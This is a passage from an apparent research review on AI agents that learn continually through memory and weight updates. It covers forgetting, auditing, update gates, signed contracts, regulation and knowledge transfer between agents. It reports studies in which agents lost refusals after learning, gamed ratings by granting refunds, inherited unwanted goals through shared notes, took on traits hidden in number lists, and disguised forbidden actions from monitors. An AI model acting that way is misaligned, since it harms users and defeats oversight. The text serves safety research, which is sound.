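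*PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the correct one. The agent can replace the sentence in a text memory, but summaries, links and saved computations based on the old policy may remain. The paper calls for "cascading forgetting", in which a correction or deletion also invalidates these derived items. Current systems seem to do this poorly. *Always-On Agents*, a survey, cites a benchmark in which they scored 3% and 1% on two tests of whether changes carried through to dependent entries. It also cites a study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did worse than an empty memory.

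Removing a fact from a network's weights is harder still. A database can replace a deleted row with a *tombstone*, a marker that makes other parts of the system remove their copies. The survey points out that nobody can do the same for a fact spread across the weights. *Machine unlearning* methods try to remove the influence of particular data, but if training had several stages, the result depends on the order of those stages, so the operator needs the full training history. A dishonest operator could also keep the data and still pass a check meant to confirm its removal.

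Deletion can conflict with auditing. If a tamper-evident log has to keep every entry forever, a clinic can't remove a patient's recording from it. The clinic could store recordings separately and log only an identifier, a time and the reason for each deletion. An auditor could then confirm the deletion, but could no longer check whether what the agent learned from the recording was right.

### Undoing actions

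*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the topics they cover. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, compared with 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and 27 for *rollback*, which means undoing a change and its effects. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. These counts are estimates for one collection, not a census. Still, most of the search rounds specifically looked for neglected topics such as rollback and deletion, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from searching only for work on retrieval.

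The 27 works cover tasks of very different difficulty. Restoring a note is fairly simple, cancelling a half-finished job is harder, and some effects on the world cannot be undone. Restoring an agent's memory can also cause new harm. Suppose the robot asks the pharmacy to prepare a medicine, and a technician then restores its memory to an hour earlier. The robot has no record of the request, so it may order the medicine again. A store therefore has to preserve the list of actions the agent has completed in the outside world, even when it restores everything else.

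### Audit debt

An agent may reuse a rule for months after someone last checked it. Each reuse depends on that check still being valid, even if conditions have changed since. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this problem *audit debt*. If the robot adds ten rules a week and the clinic's staff can check six, they will have 208 unchecked rules after a year, as well as older rules that need rechecking.

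Ding and colleagues looked for four safeguards in systems that accumulate knowledge: limits on which experiences an agent may reuse, a record of lineage, readable contents, and retesting against a benchmark. They found examples of each but no store that combined all four. One self-modifying agent, for instance, tests each change before accepting it but doesn't repeat the test when later tasks differ. Their survey focuses on AI systems that do research, so the finding may not apply to every kind of agent.

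KEEL, the system that ties written lessons to individual checks, comes fairly close. But it rechecks claims only through the agent's ordinary tasks, so a claim the agent rarely uses could keep an outdated status for a long time.

The clinic could reduce its audit debt by recording the conditions under which each rule was checked. For a rule about how long the robot takes to travel down a corridor, these might include the sensor, the floor surface and the robot's wheels. If any of them changed, the clinic would queue the rule for retesting. This would take less work than checking every rule each month, but it would miss changes in conditions that nobody had thought to list.

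## Evaluating an agent that keeps changing

Suppose the clinic tests the delivery robot for a week in January, approves it and puts it to work. By June the robot has rewritten many of its notes and retrained its route planner every night. The clinic has to decide how far the January results still apply to the robot.

### How a test goes out of date

When a developer freezes a model's weights before testing it, people use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this stops being true if a model trains on its users' responses. In its example, a coding assistant passes a test by refusing to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, many for legitimate reasons. An assistant that trains on user satisfaction could gradually learn to give in whenever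 somebody objects, even if nobody attacks it. It could also learn about security flaws from the researchers who use it, so the original test would understate what it can do.

That article is about changes to weights and treats memory as easier to deal with, because an operator can delete a harmful document. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a problem that affects written memory too. Developers can put a new model through thousands of test scenarios, but they can't easily give it the months of memory that it will later build up. They could generate a memory of the same size, but it probably wouldn't contain the same chains of cause and effect. The delivery robot, for example, might avoid corridor B because of a faulty sensor, so it rarely meets the nurses who work there and never learns which of them can sign for medicine. A tester who invented 500 notes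 would be unlikely to invent that sequence. The post suggests testing the working agent at regular intervals instead, which takes a lot of resources. It adds that simpler tests may well be enough for agents that learn through text and stay close to the tested version.

Frequent testing can also make a test less reliable. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models may adapt to evaluations they encounter repeatedly. Even if the clinic tests a disposable copy of the robot, the robot will come to fit the same hundred scenarios if the clinic keeps only the updates that do well on them. Some of the scenarios therefore have to be new each time.

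Chan suggests *metamorphic testing* as one method that might still work on an agent that keeps changing. The tester alters something that shouldn't matter and checks that the agent's behaviour stays the same. For example, the robot should treat a ward door the same way whether it is carrying linen or medicine. The clinic can check this without knowing the right way to treat the door, so the test still works after the clinic changes its rules about doors. However, a robot that pushes every door would also pass. Chan acknowledges that such methods are untried on continually learning models and probably insufficient.

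### What forgetting scores measure

Researchers already have standard measures for agents that learn a sequence of tasks. Pan and colleagues write the agent's score on task j, after it has learned tasks 1 to i, as a number between 0 and 1. If p(i, j) is that score, the average performance after task i is

A(i) = [p(i, 1) + p(i, 2) + … + p(i, i)] ÷ i

and the forgetting of task i, after all N tasks, is

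F(i) = max(p(i, i) − p(N, i), 0)

Suppose the robot learns the office, the clinic and the library in turn, and its operator measures how many deliveries it completes in each.

| Building | After learning the office | After the clinic | After the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Clinic | | 90% | 85% |
| Library | | | 95% |

The final average performance is (75 + 85 + 95) ÷ 3 = 85%. The robot's score has fallen by 15 percentage points in the office and 5 in the clinic, so its average forgetting is 10 points. The formula leaves out the library because the robot has learned nothing since. It also leaves out the period when the robot completed only 60% of its office deliveries, because it compares only two moments. If a score rises after the agent has moved on, the formula counts this as zero forgetting, so gains on one task can't cancel losses on another.

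None of these numbers shows whether the deliveries were safe. The robot could complete 90% of its deliveries in both January and June, but by June it might be taking a shortcut through an isolation ward. Rare accidents also hardly affect an average. An operator can partly fix this by testing the agent in situations where it should refuse or stop, and using its score before release as the starting point. The formula then measures how much caution the agent has lost, but only in those situations.

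*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that ordinary memory updates reduced agents' performance on old tasks by an average of 2.3%, and that protecting entries with a good record cut the loss to 0.7%. These losses are small, but the study measured only whether agents keep their abilities. Experiments on safety have found much larger changes.

### Safety can decline as agents learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on software problems. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed, and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the practice, but only 54.4% with its strategies in the context. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter, so the fall in refusals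 overstates the immediate harm but still shows a large loss of caution.

The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. The refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. That is a useful improvement for one added instruction, but it restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of interactions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to agents based on seven models. The histories contained ratings that rewarded a shortcut. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breaths. The agents never behaved unsafely in these cases without the histories, but did so 71.8% of the time on average with them. Because the researchers designed the histories to encourage unsafe behavior, this figure doesn't show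 how often it would occur in ordinary use.

They also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten questions every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. When the researchers instead let models train their own weights, safety declined gradually. Monthly tests could therefore work fairly well for slow changes in weights but miss a sudden change caused by one new memory.

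The refund case shows how a readable record can help explain an update. But it concerns a single run, and the researchers inferred the cause from the log. Removing the refund from the agent's memory and repeating the later rounds would have been a stronger test.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from the group that had tampered with agents' memories to see whether the agents used them. The researchers let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing household chores, then gave them harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. In agents that kept learning during use, it rose early and didn't return to its initial level, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

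To check whether longer prompts were responsible, the researchers removed the stored experience and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. These are some of the rates of unsafe behaviour:

| Model and setting | Before learning | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, websites | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, websites | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
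| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, websites | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

So length alone doesn't explain the decline. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the content of the memories caused it, because memories of completed tasks encourage the agent to act. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that agents often do equally well when irrelevant text replaces their lessons. The new control moved the extra text into the general instructions, so it doesn't rule out that any block of advice in the usual place makes an agent more likely to act. Putting harmless but irrelevant lessons in that place would show whether it does.

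Part of the increase also reflects greater competence. The researchers examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that some memories had mainly taught the agent to format its output correctly. This was the main cause in 38.9% of cases for Claude in the household tests. The agent may have been just as willing to do harm before but failed for technical reasons. An operator would want to know about both kinds of change, though better safety training would address only the loss of caution.

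Adding memories of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made agents refuse more harmless requests. Memories from harmless tasks are more troubling for an auditor, because each looked harmless by itself, yet retrieving more of them made behaviour worse. An auditor could read every memory, correctly approve each one, and still end up with an unsafe agent.

### Approving updates one at a time

An operator can require each update to pass a check before it reaches the working agent. The clinic might hold the robot's new notes in a queue, try each one on a copy of the robot, and adopt only those that pass. This should prevent many bad updates, but even a check with a small error rate will probably let some through over many updates.

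Suppose the robot proposes 50 harmful updates over a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. On average, 2.5 will get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the check would have to miss only about one harmful update in a thousand.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 50 updates exploit the same blind spot, there might be a 95% chance that the check stops every one and a 5% chance that it stops none. The average number of harmful updates that get through is still 2.5, but the robot would usually have none and occasionally have 50. In this case, adding a second check helps only if it is a different kind of check.

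Making a gate stricter can stop the agent from learning. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, argue that an evaluation should count the useful updates a gate turns away. Their gate runs the proposed version and an earlier version from the same starting situations and compares how often each succeeds. The proposed version's success rate must rise by a set amount on the new task and fall by no more than, say, 5 percentage points on any old one. The gate accepts an update if the evidence shows that it meets every condition, rejects it if the evidence shows that it fails one, and otherwise postpones the decision.

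The number of trials needed depends heavily on the statistical method. One common method uses only the fact that the difference between two outcomes can't exceed 1 in either direction. With three comparisons and a 5% limit on wrong approvals, it needs 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison to show that an old skill is intact, even if the two versions get identical results every time. At two minutes per trial, the robot would have to run continuously for 35 days to complete all 25,374 trials. Ma and Wu's preferred method counts how often the two versions' outcomes differ. If they never do, it needs 117 pairs per comparison, or 702 trials in total, which would take about 23 hours. Showing an improvement on the new task can take more trials.

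The gate also has to account for repeated attempts, since a bad update may eventually pass if the agent keeps submitting variations of it. Ma and Wu therefore spread one error budget over all attempts. With a total budget δ, attempt t gets 6δ/(π²t²). If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, no matter how many attempts the agent makes, but later updates need more evidence than earlier ones.

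Ma and Wu tested several rules on a simulated agent that learns to push objects of varying mobility. The agent learned two tasks at the start and eight more one after another, with up to 2,000 trials available to check each update. They counted a missed opportunity whenever at least one proposed update met every condition but the agent adopted none of the updates that did.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting |
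|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Accept all updates, trained on new data only | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Accept all updates, trained on old and new data | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Gate using the common method | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Gate counting differing outcomes | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The gate that used the common method never approved a harmful update, but only because it never approved anything. The better gate also approved no harmful updates, but it missed most of its opportunities, and its agent ended far behind one that had no gate and kept training on old data. In this simulator, the choice of training method mattered more than the gate. The simulator was very easy, with one action per attempt and clearly separated tasks, so the ranking may not hold for a real robot. The study is most useful for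 showing that an agent can fail to learn anything even when its gate makes no bad approvals.

A gate also needs a suitable version to compare against. Suppose an agent's success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The latest version is only 4 points below the first, so a gate that compared those two with a 5-point tolerance would allow the change. Comparing each version only with the previous one would let small losses add up. Ma and Wu's gate keeps an earlier version as the reference and replaces it only after showing that the new version does at least as well.

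This check protects only the tasks on the list. The clinic could add safety scenarios to the list, but a harm that occurs once in 10,000 deliveries would rarely appear in a few hundred trials. Testing each note separately would miss notes that are harmful only in combination, so the check has to test each new note together with the rest of the store.

### Setting limits in advance

An operator could limit what any update lets the agent do, instead of judging everything it learns. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable contract for each robot. It lists the robot's purpose, prohibited actions, authority, capabilities, memory format and permitted bodies, as well as who may update it and how auditors examine it. A cryptographic fingerprint of the contract serves as the robot's identity, so the robot's weights, notes and skills can change without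 changing its identity.

The delivery robot's contract might allow it to enter wards and corridors but not the medicine store. If the robot learns a faster route to a ward, it can adopt the route by itself, and the system logs the update. If it learns a skill that involves entering the medicine store, the skill can't take effect until the operator signs a new contract. Signing changes the fingerprint and leaves a public record. Before each action, a separate monitor works out what the action would affect, without having to interpret the robot's weights, and blocks the action if the effect falls outside the contract.

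Qin and colleagues tested monitors of this kind in software against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A monitor that checked only the action's name let 75% through, while one that traced the action's real effects let none through. They had developed the tracing monitor after some of these disguises defeated simpler monitors, so new disguises could still get past it. Its guarantee also requires reliably determining an action's effects, which is possible for a restricted set of actions but not for arbitrary programs.

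Qin and colleagues also tried using a test of 24 questions to detect whether somebody had replaced one model with another. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24. A longer test might separate them, but any fixed test leaves out some behaviour, so Qin and colleagues prefer to base authority on signed limits rather than behavioural tests.

Signed limits would do little about the refund problem, however, because that agent had permission to give refunds and learned to give too many. The delivery robot is likewise allowed to push doors, so it doesn't exceed its authority when it jams the ward door. The proposal also depends on people writing sensible contracts and reading what they sign. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that operators may sign without thinking if requests come too often, and they know of no demonstration that takes one robot through the whole process.

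Regulators can also approve planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", such as one for scan-reading software that will need retraining for new scanners. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each. Other changes may still require one, and the guidance is not legally binding.

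The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and *Article 15* requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later learning. The law firm Cooley reports that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA. The omnibus also amended Article 43, but the European Commission's online text doesn't yet include the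 new wording, so providers should check the exception for planned changes against the amended law. The American and European approaches both suit an agent that learns within a stated range, such as travel times for known corridors, better than one whose developer can't predict what it will learn.

### What a readable store adds

If the robot learns through notes, the clinic can compare two versions of the folder and use the differences to choose tests. Suppose the clinic's full set of 2,000 scenarios takes 67 hours to run, and last night's update changed only one note, about motorised doors. The clinic can run just the 60 scenarios that involve such doors, which takes two hours. An opaque update to the robot's weights would give the clinic little basis for choosing which scenarios to run.

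But an update can change how an agent behaves in situations that the update's text doesn't mention. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, notes about ordinary websites made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, and a search for notes about harmful requests would not have found them. The clinic should therefore add a fixed set of safety scenarios to the ones it chooses from the changed notes. With 200 of these, each check would take just under nine hours, so it could still run overnight.

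Removing a single entry to measure its effect works best when that entry has a large influence, as the rewarded refund seems to have had. If many notes each encourage the robot to finish deliveries quickly, the clinic would have to remove them as a group, and also test the robot with no notes at all.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, ran this last comparison on language models whose memories mixed correct and misleading entries, and found that the models were much safer without the memories. Such a test doesn't require anyone to read the entries, so an operator could also run it on an opaque memory if it could be detached from the model. Reading the entries becomes useful afterwards, when somebody has to decide which ones to correct.

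Xie and colleagues also gave models a tool for correcting misleading memories, along with safety instructions. With Qwen3-235B, the share of unsafe answers to questions fell from 76.9% to 20.4% in the first round, compared with a fall to 49.1% with the safety instructions alone. In tasks where the misleading memories were procedures for using software, the unsafe share fell only from 77.1% to 69.5%. Editable memories can therefore make a large difference, but they help much less when the misleading memory is a plausible sequence of steps.

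In that experiment, the models made the corrections themselves. Shao and colleagues found the rewarded refund by reading logs after their tests had revealed the problem. A readable store could plausibly benefit audits, but neither study measured whether it helps an auditor catch harmful updates that would otherwise pass.

A direct test would plant harmful updates among harmless ones in several copies of an agent. One group of auditors would get the store and a set of behavioural tests, another would get only the tests, and both would have the same number of hours. The researchers would count the harmful updates each group caught and the harmless ones it rejected. Some of the planted updates should be sets of notes that are harmless individually but dangerous together, because auditors who trust their reading are most likely to approve those.

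## Passing knowledge safely between tasks and agents

The library buys its own delivery robot, and the clinic offers to share what its robot has learned. A rule that was safe in the clinic can be unsafe in the library, even if nobody changes a word of it.

### Measuring transfer

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on how well an agent learns a new task. A common measure compares the agent's average score while it learns the task with that of an agent that starts from scratch:

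FT = (A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

A is the average with earlier learning and B is the average without it. Both are measured over the same amount of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot with no earlier learning completes 60% of its deliveries during its first month in the library. If a robot that has already learned the office and the clinic completes 70%, its forward transfer is (0.7 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.25, which means its earlier learning has removed a quarter of the failures. If it completes 50%, its forward transfer is −0.25, which is negative transfer.

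The score has a maximum of 1 but can fall far below −1. On an easy task where B is 90%, a robot that reaches 45% scores −4.5, so one such task can dominate an average. Like the forgetting scores, this score doesn't measure whether the robot works safely.

*Reset & Distill* (2024) found that negative transfer is widespread in continual reinforcement learning. To avoid it, the method resets the network that learns each new task, then trains another network to imitate both the new skill and the old ones. The reset keeps old weights from interfering with new learning, but also from speeding it up.

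### New tasks, new buildings and new robots

Suppose the clinic's robot starts collecting linen as well as delivering medicine. Its facts about doors still hold because the building is the same, but hurrying may be wrong with a heavy linen cart. Transferring lessons safely to a new task therefore requires a record of the purpose each one served. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for handling PDF files raised scores by 11.7 and 6.2 percentage points in the two job roles it was developed for, but using one role's version in the other lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

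Smaller pieces of knowledge seem to travel better. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested eleven models and found that skills for part of a task could help with other tasks, while skills for a whole task did harm. For the robot, this would be the difference between "how to call the lift" and "how to deliver the pharmacy's morning order". Skills written as text also transferred better than skills written as code. (Combining learned tasks with logic avoids further training, but only within one environment.)

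The facts behind a rule may be false in a new building, so somebody has to check them again. A change of subject matter can be a bigger obstacle than a change of model. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) swapped memories between two models and found that the swapped memories often still worked better than no memory. Memories transferred much less well to a different set of questions. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from memories of other kinds of programming, mostly through working habits such as checking a change before submitting it. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. However, these reasons for success were sorted by a language model, whose judgement can't establish that the agents needed the content of those memories.

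Skills passed from the clinic's robot to the library's must also work on a robot that may be heavier, see less well or run on a different model. The library's robot shouldn't acquire the clinic robot's mistakes or goals along with its skills.

### Sharing opaque knowledge

Agents can share what they have learned in a form that no one can read. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) keeps a network's weights fixed and learns a separate *mask* for each task. The mask controls which connections the agent uses. New masks don't overwrite old ones, so the agent forgets nothing, and it can start a new task with a weighted mixture of old masks. One version of the method solved problems where random exploration earns a reward in fewer than six of every million episodes.

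In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023), several agents learn different sequences of tasks and request relevant masks from each other. A clinic could log where each mask came from and delete the mask later, so even opaque knowledge can have good provenance. But a technician couldn't read a mask to find out what it would make the robot do, and a mask only works with the network it was learned on.

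Sharing data between models can also pass on traits that no one intended to share. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the basic experiment, as explained in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

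Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists pass on a trait only if teacher and student share an original model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models with known training histories. With a shared original model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did so, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points. A shared original model therefore isn't necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without one, with exceptions of up to 61 points.

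*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activations in a particular direction. Parts of that shift are specific to the model and affect even the numbers it chooses. A student built from the same model can imitate those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it love owls.

Reading the data does little to reveal the teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Part of the preference was therefore in how often each number appeared, which nobody would recognise as a fondness for an animal.

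The training method strongly affects how readily students pick up a teacher's traits. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adapters, which developers often train instead of the whole network, and reported that medium-sized adapters passed on traits best. Feng and colleagues corrected this result by tuning the learning rate for each size, and found that smaller adapters were consistently more susceptible. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, students named the cat 3% of the time with whole-network training and 87% with the smallest adapter. Penalizing large weight changes and adding more distinct examples also strengthened the effect.

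Developers of continually learning agents use similar penalties to prevent forgetting. Feng and colleagues didn't test such agents, but their results suggest that a small, bounded update may pass on more than its developer intended.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the student's standing instructions. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals, compared with 13.0% with no instructions and 0.9% with instructions that called it Qwen. An auditor who tested it only with the Qwen instructions would have missed the change.

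All these students learned by training their weights. A robot with fixed weights doesn't learn this way when it reads another robot's notes, but a hybrid agent that later trains on those notes might.

### Sharing advice and skills that people can read

An early method makes the shared knowledge visible one action at a time. Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, let a teacher trained on one task recommend actions to a student learning another. The teacher has two estimates of the value of each situation s. V_old comes from its own task. V_new starts as a copy, and the teacher keeps correcting it with the student's results. The teacher gives advice only if the two are close:

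|V_new(s) − V_old(s)| ≤ ε

Suppose the clinic's robot (the teacher) advises the library's robot (the student), with ε set to 0.5. At a junction, the teacher's old estimate is 6 and its corrected one is 5.8. The gap is smaller than ε, so it recommends a corridor. At an unfamiliar door, the estimates are 8 and 3, so it gives no advice and the student chooses. The teacher observes for a while before advising, then advises less often over time so that the student can eventually outgrow it.

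In one test, the teacher had learned to cross a set of rooms without doors, while the student had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The teacher advised heading straight for the locked door, but the value check suppressed this advice until the student had the key. The student earned 66% more reward than one trained from scratch. The researchers then used a teacher trained on one Atari game to advise students on ten others. Nine students improved, and the tenth lost 10%. When the researchers instead copied all the teacher's weights and continued training, only three games improved and the worst result was a 90% loss. They reported the best of up to three settings of ε, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

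An observer can list every situation in which the teacher gave advice and what it recommended. But the values come from networks, so the observer can't see why one door counted as familiar and another as strange.

Language-model agents can pass on whole skills in writing. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. Other studies found losses as well as gains. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave skills from GPT-5.5 to four models. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) moved skills among five models, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) had two small models answer questions from each other's notes.

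| Study | What moved | Receiving model | Score without it | Score with it | Score with the receiver's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillRevise* | GPT-5.5's skills | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| *WikiSkill* | A small Qwen model's maths skills | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.0% | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| *WikiSkill* | The same model's spreadsheet skills | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 76.6% |
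| Goyal and Ray | Qwen2.5's notes | Llama 3.1 | About 0% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Goyal and Ray | Llama 3.1's notes | Qwen2.5 | About 0% | 33.9% | 47.2% |

The *SkillRevise* figures cover only tasks that GPT-5.5 had itself solved, which favours its skills.

The spreadsheet skills were readable, but they reduced Gemini's successes by almost two thirds. They contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. These workarounds prevented Gemini from writing complete scripts, and a long series of checks used up its allowed steps. A reviewer could have read the single-line instruction, but to spot the problem they would have needed to know that Gemini worked better without it.

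A model can also write a good procedure that it can't follow. The skills the small Qwen model wrote for searching long documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger Qwen model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model tended to lose track of the steps and go back to its usual way of reading.

Goyal and Ray found that most of the loss with notes came from facts the writer had left out. When the models recorded facts in a fixed form, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", changing which model wrote them changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. That form suited their artificial histories unusually well, and many useful lessons wouldn't fit it. Written memory can also leave out habits. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra's written memory to weaker models that control simulated robots. The memory helped them, but low-level control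 habits it didn't mention failed to transfer.

### Preventing catastrophic decisions

Pan and colleagues suggested that readable knowledge may reduce catastrophic decisions in settings such as autonomous driving. Suppose the clinic's robot has learned to take a ramp at full speed, and the library adopts the rule. To prevent an accident, the rule has to include its conditions of use, such as a dry floor and a load under 20 kilograms. The robot has to detect when one of these conditions fails and then slow down, even if it expects more reward for going fast.

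The rule fails if any one of these points fails. If the written conditions cover 95% of dangerous situations, the robot detects 95% of those, and it obeys the rule in 95% of the cases it detects, the rule protects it in about 86% of dangerous situations (0.95³).

There is some evidence on each requirement separately. KEEL makes agents write down the limits of each skill. Campbell and colleagues' teacher detects a mismatch between tasks, but only by learning from the student's results. That is acceptable in a video game, but a robot might have to fall down the ramp before the teacher withheld its advice. Their method also assumes that the student always obeys, but an agent may not follow written instructions, as the small Qwen model's trouble with its own skills shows.

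None of these experiments shows that a readable store prevents catastrophic decisions. They measured average scores, not rare disasters, and didn't compare readable and opaque stores that held the same knowledge. Readable memories can also make driving worse. Xiong and colleagues' path-planning agent did worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored nothing new. A readable store would more plausibly prevent catastrophic decisions if software outside the agent enforced the conditions. A speed limiter connected to a floor sensor could apply the ramp rule whether or not the robot had learned to follow it, but somebody would still have to write the right conditions, and the sensor would have to work.

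### How errors and goals spread

Text is easy to share, which also makes it easy to spread things nobody wants. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent keeps everything it has learned in files, it can pass on its goals by copying those files, without anyone stealing a model's weights. The post still considers opaque memories shared by many agents more worrying, because people would find it harder to notice what was spreading.

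Honest mistakes can persist in this way. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted wrong values into an agent's memory during simulated conversations. The agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and it quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 points when it did. Independent records therefore protect well against such errors, but sharing can destroy their independence. If ten robots copy one mistaken note, a later reader may mistake the copies for ten independent confirmations. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this loss of provenance among the main failures of shared memory, along with leaks to unauthorised readers, outdated facts and unresolved contradictions.

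Goals can spread through notes as well. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an unwanted goal that it couldn't carry out in its current session. A later agent with ordinary instructions inherited its memory. This later agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs when the researchers had stated the goal explicitly to the first agent, and in 18% when they had described only its values. It never did so in the control runs, where the first agent also had ordinary instructions. The researchers had searched for instructions that produced this behaviour, so the figures show that it can happen but don't measure how often it would in normal use.

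In five of eight tests with a growing memory, these goals remained about as effective after 100 unrelated sessions. In another test, an agent recognised the inherited note as hostile and wrote a warning next to it, and later agents stopped acting on the note. Weaker models could also influence stronger ones. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a goal in five of eight runs when GPT-5 Mini had written the note, but in only one of eight when GPT-5.6 Sol had written it.

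*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on to other agents. The researchers gave one member of a six-agent programming team such an idea and found that it could spread through messages and memory files. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, such as enthusiasm for whales, and several models resisted the harmful ones completely. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. The researchers describe the risk as "real but currently limited".

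### Screening text before sharing it

An operator can check a note before other agents see it, which is an advantage over sharing weights. Das and colleagues had a language model screen each new note, and this cut the spread of unwanted goals from 58% to 27% of runs. Screening worked better for clearly harmful goals, where the rate fell from 48% to 14%, than for goals that were undesirable only in context, where it fell from 68% to 40%. Notes that carry the second kind of goal can look like ordinary workplace policy, and the screening model was given only the note. Removing the memory tool didn't fully stop the spread, because agents left notes in ordinary files. The goal still took hold in 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario with unscreened memory.

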